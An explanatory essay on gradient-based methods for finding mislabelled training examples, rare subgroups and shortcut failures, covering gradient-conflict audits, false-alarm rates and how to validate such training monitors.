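Rare examples and mislabelled ones both tend to keep large gradients for a long time, because the model learns common patterns first and fits the exceptions later. Scores based on gradient length, such as GraNd, therefore rank both near the top, even though a developer wants the model to learn the rare examples and ignore the wrong labels.

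*Estimating informativeness of samples with Smooth Unique Information* (2021) scores each training example by an estimate of how much information it adds that the others don't. Mislabelled images scored higher on average than correctly labelled ones, but so did 200 correctly labelled cats in a "pets" class that also contained 4,000 dogs. A high score can therefore come from either a wrong label or a rare subgroup. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) describes the same problem with the model's uncertainty, which can't reliably separate mislabelled examples from difficult but correctly labelled ones.

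Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, looked for a measurement that distinguishes mislabelled examples from rare ones. They trained a network on half the data until it fitted every label, then trained it only on the other half and recorded when it began to misclassify each example from the first half for good. The network forgot mislabelled examples quickly because the second half contained many similar images with the right label, while it forgot rare examples more slowly because little in the second half contradicted them.

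To test this, they built a dataset in which each class had five subclasses of 32 to 500 images. The time the network took to learn an image depended strongly on the size of its subclass, but the time it took to forget the image hardly did. Someone using forgetting time would therefore be less likely to mistake a small subclass for label noise. In another experiment, deleting the images that the network learned last reduced accuracy more than deleting random ones, probably because many of the late-learned images were rare and useful.

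The separation fails for groups that contradict a misleading clue, which can look just like sets of wrong labels. When the task was to tell horses from airplanes, the images that the network forgot first included airplanes on green backgrounds and horses against blue sky. Their labels were correct, but the second half of the data was full of horses on green and airplanes on blue, which pulled the predictions the wrong way. A mislabelled member of a rare group should cause the opposite mistake and look correctly labelled, because the second half has few similar images to correct it.

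A more recent method, from *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026), compares the pattern of each example's gradient instead of its length. It divides the absolute value of each gradient entry by the sum of those values, which shows where in the network the example would cause the most change. It then compares this pattern with the average pattern for each class, gives the example the label of the closest other class, and computes the pattern again. If the pattern fits better under the new label, the method flags the example.

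On photographs where about 40% of the human labels were wrong, the new method separated wrong from right labels with an AUC of 0.97, even after the network had memorised 99% of the wrong ones. Gradient length reached only 0.75. The new method did better because it divides by the total, which removes the effect of saturation.

On CIFAR-100 with correct labels, where every flag is a false alarm, the method flagged 9.0% of the examples after two epochs. It flagged 65% of the images that the network still misclassified, but only 3.6% of the others. Most of these early flags were for images the network hadn't learned yet, and a neglected group may be flagged for the same reason. The false alarms dropped to 1.0% after 40 epochs. Li and colleagues did not test rare groups, so it is unclear whether the method would avoid flagging waterbirds photographed on land, which partly resemble another class.

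### Whether a shared direction identifies a real group

Another proposal is to check whether the gradients of the unusual examples point in the same direction. GRASP, by Zeng and colleagues, uses this idea, treating tight clusters of gradients as groups and isolated gradients as errors.

This works for errors that have nothing in common, but many label errors are systematic. Suppose the model gives two small sets of lesions a 90% probability of being malignant, and the training label for all of them is "benign". The first set is a rare benign type that the model misclassifies, and the second is a malignant type that one hospital always miscodes as benign. The model's error, p − y, is 0.9 in both sets. Lesions of the same type look alike, so their gradients are also similar, and each set forms a tight cluster. The clusters reveal a systematic error, but only a biopsy can show whether the model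 or the label is wrong.

Even when labels are wrong at random, the mislabelled examples can have gradients that point in a similar direction. In *On Emergence of Clean-Priority Learning in Early Stopped Neural Networks*, Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin (2023) reversed some labels at random in two-class problems. Reversing a label changes the sign of p − y and therefore reverses the gradient. In an untrained network, correctly labelled images of the same digit have similar gradients, so the mislabelled images of that digit also have gradients similar to each other, at nearly 180 degrees to the correctly labelled ones. With more classes, the gradients of mislabelled examples vary more because the wrong labels differ. If only a few labels are wrong, there may also be too few mislabelled examples for a clustering algorithm to group.

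Some systematic errors can be detected. Li and colleagues changed 40% of the labels in certain classes to one fixed, similar class, for example from "truck" to "automobile". Their method detected the wrong labels with an AUC of 0.99 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.81 for the loss. But the wrong labels were randomly distributed within each class, and most labels were correct. The hospital's error is harder to detect because it affects every lesion of one type, leaving no correctly labelled examples for comparison.

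A shared gradient direction is still useful for deciding which examples to inspect. Reading ten examples from a tight cluster may reveal one cause that explains them all, whereas scattered examples may each have a different cause.

### An audit of gradient conflict

Gradient conflict between two objectives determines only the effect of the next small step, but many researchers measure it during training and assume that reducing it will produce a better model. In *Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding–Generation Trade-off?*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption for models that both answer questions about images (understanding) and produce images (generation).

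The researchers used two artificial tasks so that they could train many models. Each image was a 5 × 5 grid of coloured cells. The model had to turn a description into a grid and answer questions about a grid, such as the colour of a cell. The main experiment combined seven training methods, three mixtures of data and three random seeds, giving 63 configurations. Most of the methods differed in how they combined the two tasks' gradients. The researchers measured 372 saved copies of the models from these runs and 30 others. The outcome was the mean accuracy on the two tasks.

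No directional measure taken a quarter of the way through training predicted the final outcome. The strongest correlation in the paper's summary has an absolute value of 0.145, but the full results include a slightly stronger one, −0.198 for the average size of the conflict. Both confidence intervals include zero. With 63 runs, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.36, so it could have missed a weaker one.

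The averages for five of the seven methods show why conflict was such a poor guide.

| Method | Understanding | Generation | Cosine between gradients | Norm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum of the gradients | 63.0% | 99.8% | 0.001 | 0.025 |
| Removing conflicting parts (PCGrad) | 64.1% | 99.9% | 0.000 | 0.027 |
| Shortest weighted mean (MGDA) | 38.9% | 100.0% | 0.123 | 0.004 |
| Weighting by number of tokens | 62.2% | 60.7% | 0.000 | 0.339 |
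| SOAP-style optimizer | 54.3% | 0.0% | 0.002 | 0.476 |

The SOAP-style optimizer never learned to generate grids, yet its cosine was almost the same as that of the plain sum. MGDA, the method with the best-aligned gradients, did by far the worst on understanding. Like GRAIN, it uses a weighted mean that puts most of the weight on the shorter gradient, here the one for generation. A small step in the direction of this mean raises neither loss but does little to improve understanding.

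### Why the norm ratio looked predictive

The norm ratio is the length of the generation gradient divided by the length of the understanding gradient. Among saved copies from configurations that had mastered generation, it had almost no correlation with the outcome (+0.02). It can still look like a useful warning sign, because the correlation across all 252 saved copies from the main experiment was −0.65.

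Saturation explains the difference. Once a model generates grids correctly, its generation gradient shrinks and the norm ratio falls. If it never learns to generate them, the gradient stays large, the ratio stays high, and the mean accuracy is low. The ratio therefore separated models that had failed at generation from models that had succeeded, which their generation accuracy already showed, but it could not rank the successful ones. It also gave no early warning. A quarter of the way through training, its correlation with the final outcome was −0.006. The ordinary training loss at that point was a better predictor, with a correlation of −0.42.

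### Suppressing conflict

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether conflict causes worse outcomes. At every step, they removed some or all of the generation gradient's component along the understanding gradient. Removing all of it lowered mean accuracy by 0.002, far less than the typical difference of 0.037 between random seeds.

This is weak evidence that reducing conflict never helps, because there was hardly any conflict to remove. Without the intervention, conflict averaged only 0.005 on a scale where directly opposed gradients score 1. The result might differ on a task with strong conflict.

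This setting is also very different from detecting hidden groups. The models had only 3 to 7 million parameters, the data were synthetic, and the two "groups" were large tasks that the researchers defined. The outcome measure was an average, so a gain on one task could offset a loss on the other. Pooling seven methods could also hide a relationship that holds within each one. Still, after this result, anyone who wants to use conflict as a warning sign needs to show that it works in their own setting.

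### Conflict and the failure to drop a shortcut

In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) compared repeated runs of the same configuration and found more support for conflict as a signal. Small transformers had to classify the sum of five whole numbers as odd or even. In some training sets, the shortcut of checking whether the largest number was odd or even usually gave the right answer. A run succeeded if the model at any point correctly classified all 2,048 test exceptions, the sequences for which the shortcut was wrong.

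The researchers computed one gradient on sequences that fit the shortcut and another on the exceptions. The table gives averages over 30 runs at the end of training. An attention head is a component that combines information from different positions in the sequence.

| Model | Training examples that fit the shortcut | Cosine | Exceptions' gradient length relative to the rest | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
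| 1 layer, 1 head | 50% | −0.46 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 1 layer, 1 head | 70% | −0.95 | 2.4 | 2 |
| 1 layer, 1 head | 90% | −0.98 | 8.8 | 0 |
| 2 layers, 2 heads | 50% | 0.12 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2 layers, 2 heads | 70% | −0.50 | 2.6 | 13 |
| 2 layers, 2 heads | 90% | −0.08 | 16.8 | 23 |

In the two-layer model with evenly split data, the conflict disappeared in 28 of 30 runs, but none of the 30 succeeded. The largest number was right only half the time, so it carried no information about the answer and gave these models no shortcut to overcome. They failed to learn the rule for some other reason, which the cosine did not show.

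In the one-layer model with 90% of examples fitting the shortcut, no run succeeded, and the exceptions' gradient was still about nine times as long as the other examples' gradient at the end of training. This is almost exactly what is expected at a minimum of the average loss, where the two gradients cancel when weighted by group size, so their cosine is −1 and the ratio of their lengths is 0.9/0.1 = 9. With 70% of examples fitting the shortcut, the expected ratio is 2.3 and the measured one was 2.4. A developer might mistake the exceptions' long gradient for a sign that the model will soon learn them, but training had reached a balance that the exceptions were too few to shift.

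Within most configurations, however, the final cosine separated successful runs from unsuccessful ones, including in all four configurations in the table that had both. In the two-layer model with 90% of examples fitting the shortcut, successful runs ended with an average cosine of 0.10 and unsuccessful ones with −0.65.

No single threshold would have worked for every model. In the one-layer model, the average cosine was −0.59 for successful runs with 70% of examples fitting the shortcut, but −0.62 for unsuccessful runs with 50%, and the −0.59 comes from only two runs. These cosines were measured at the end of training, so they describe the outcome but don't predict it. Anyone who can identify the exceptions can get the same information more directly by measuring accuracy on them.

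A variation of the experiment with stronger weight decay would be a better test for a monitor. In it, 21 of the 30 runs of the two-layer model at 90% succeeded at some point, but 15 of those later went back to relying on the shortcut, and their accuracy on the exceptions actually fell. If conflict rose before that drop, it would be a useful early warning.

The models are small and the tasks are artificial, and some results depend on the task. On one variant with three possible answers, a one-layer model succeeded more often than any two-layer model.

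### False alarms when failures are rare

Suppose a statistic really does respond to failures. It catches 95% of them and wrongly flags only 5% of the other examples. If failures make up 0.1% of 100,000 examples, there are 100 failures and 99,900 other examples. The detector flags

95 + 0.05 × 99,900 = 95 + 4,995 = 5,090 examples,

of which only 95, or 1.9%, are failures. In general, if failures have share p, the detector catches a share s of them, and it wrongly flags a share f of everything else, then

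share of alarms that are right = p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f).

The table gives this share for a detector that catches 95% of failures.

| Other examples wrongly flagged | Failures are 5% of examples | Failures are 1% | Failures are 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 16% | 1.9% |
| 1% | 83% | 49% | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 91% | 49% |
| 0.01% | 99.8% | 99% | 90% |

For failures this rare, lowering the false-alarm rate matters much more than catching the last few failures. Catching all of them instead of 95% would raise the share of correct alarms only from 1.9% to 2.0%.

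Such a detector has some use, because a flagged example is about 19 times as likely to be a failure as a random one. But someone who inspected 50 random alarms would have a 39% chance of finding no failures, and might conclude that the detector doesn't work. They would need to inspect about 160 alarms to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Published results usually come from data in which the target group makes up much more than 0.1% of the examples. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) looks for the minority groups in the bird photographs, meaning birds on the wrong background. Its method flags a training image if blurring it changes the trained model's prediction, which requires no gradients. It flagged 462 of the 4,795 images, including 169 of the 240 minority images, so it caught 70.4% of the minority and 36.6% of its flags were right. If the minority made up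 0.1% of the images instead of 5%, and the method's error rates stayed the same, only about 1.1% of the flags would be right.

The same calculation applies to the label-checking method of Li and colleagues. On the photographs with about 40% wrong labels, 97% of its flags were correct. If only 0.1% of labels were wrong, about 26% of its flags would be correct, assuming the method still caught 72% of the wrong labels and, as on clean data, flagged 0.2% of the correct ones. An AUC doesn't reveal this drop because it doesn't depend on how common the failures are.

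The harm from a false alarm depends on how the flags are used. Kumar used them to give some images more weight in a second round of training, where an unnecessary increase does little harm. In this experiment, which used one dataset and one random seed, accuracy on the worst group rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, although nearly two thirds of the flags were wrong. False alarms matter much more if a doctor has to review each flagged scan. They can also do harm if a developer deletes the flagged examples, because these may include the rare group that the model most needs to learn.

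### Validating a monitor

Before relying on a monitor, a developer should plant failures of known kind and size and count how many the monitor detects. The planted failures should include both wrong labels and small, correctly labelled groups, as in the experiments of Maini and colleagues, because a monitor that flags both doesn't distinguish between them. The developer can also worsen the model's performance on a group partway through training, for example by reversing the group's rewards, and check whether the monitor flags the group before its test results fall.

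The number of tests limits what they can show. If the monitor catches all 60 planted failures, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that it misses fewer than about 5% of failures of that kind. Showing with the same confidence that it gives false alarms less than 0.1% of the time takes about 3,000 harmless cases without an alarm. If the monitor gives one result per training run, that means about 3,000 training runs, which few developers could afford.

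Planted failures can also be easier to find than natural ones. After the network had memorised the labels, Li and colleagues' method caught about 94% of randomly planted wrong labels but only about 68% of human annotators' mistakes, at similar label error rates of 20% and 17%. People tend to make mistakes on ambiguous images, which are also harder for the method.

Each result needs a matched control. For conflict between groups, the control is a set of random groups with the same size and mix of labels, as in *PRIME*. For a method that flags examples, the control is an equal number of random examples. When Li and colleagues deleted the flagged images and retrained, test accuracy rose by 11.6 points on average. Deleting equally many random images changed it by less than 2 points, so the improvement came from which images they deleted. A developer should also check the monitor on a healthy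 model and compare it with something simpler, such as the loss on each example. A further check is to look only at models that haven't already failed in an obvious way. The norm ratio in the conflict audit would have failed this check.

An intervention tests whether the suspected cause produces the signal and the harm, either by removing that cause, as in the conflict experiment, or by adding it. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, took the second approach with a 30-billion-parameter language model. They suspected that errors in the weights of individual tokens were making training unstable, so they distorted those weights in a run that had not shown the abnormal signal, to see which distortions would make it appear.

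The intervention has to change the suspected cause enough to matter, which the conflict experiment did not do. To check a suspected subgroup failure, the developer could correct the labels or add training data for the flagged group, do the same for a random group of equal size, and test both groups on new examples with independently checked answers. If only the flagged group improves, the monitor has found a real weakness. To show that training had made the group worse, the developer would still need the group's results from before the change.
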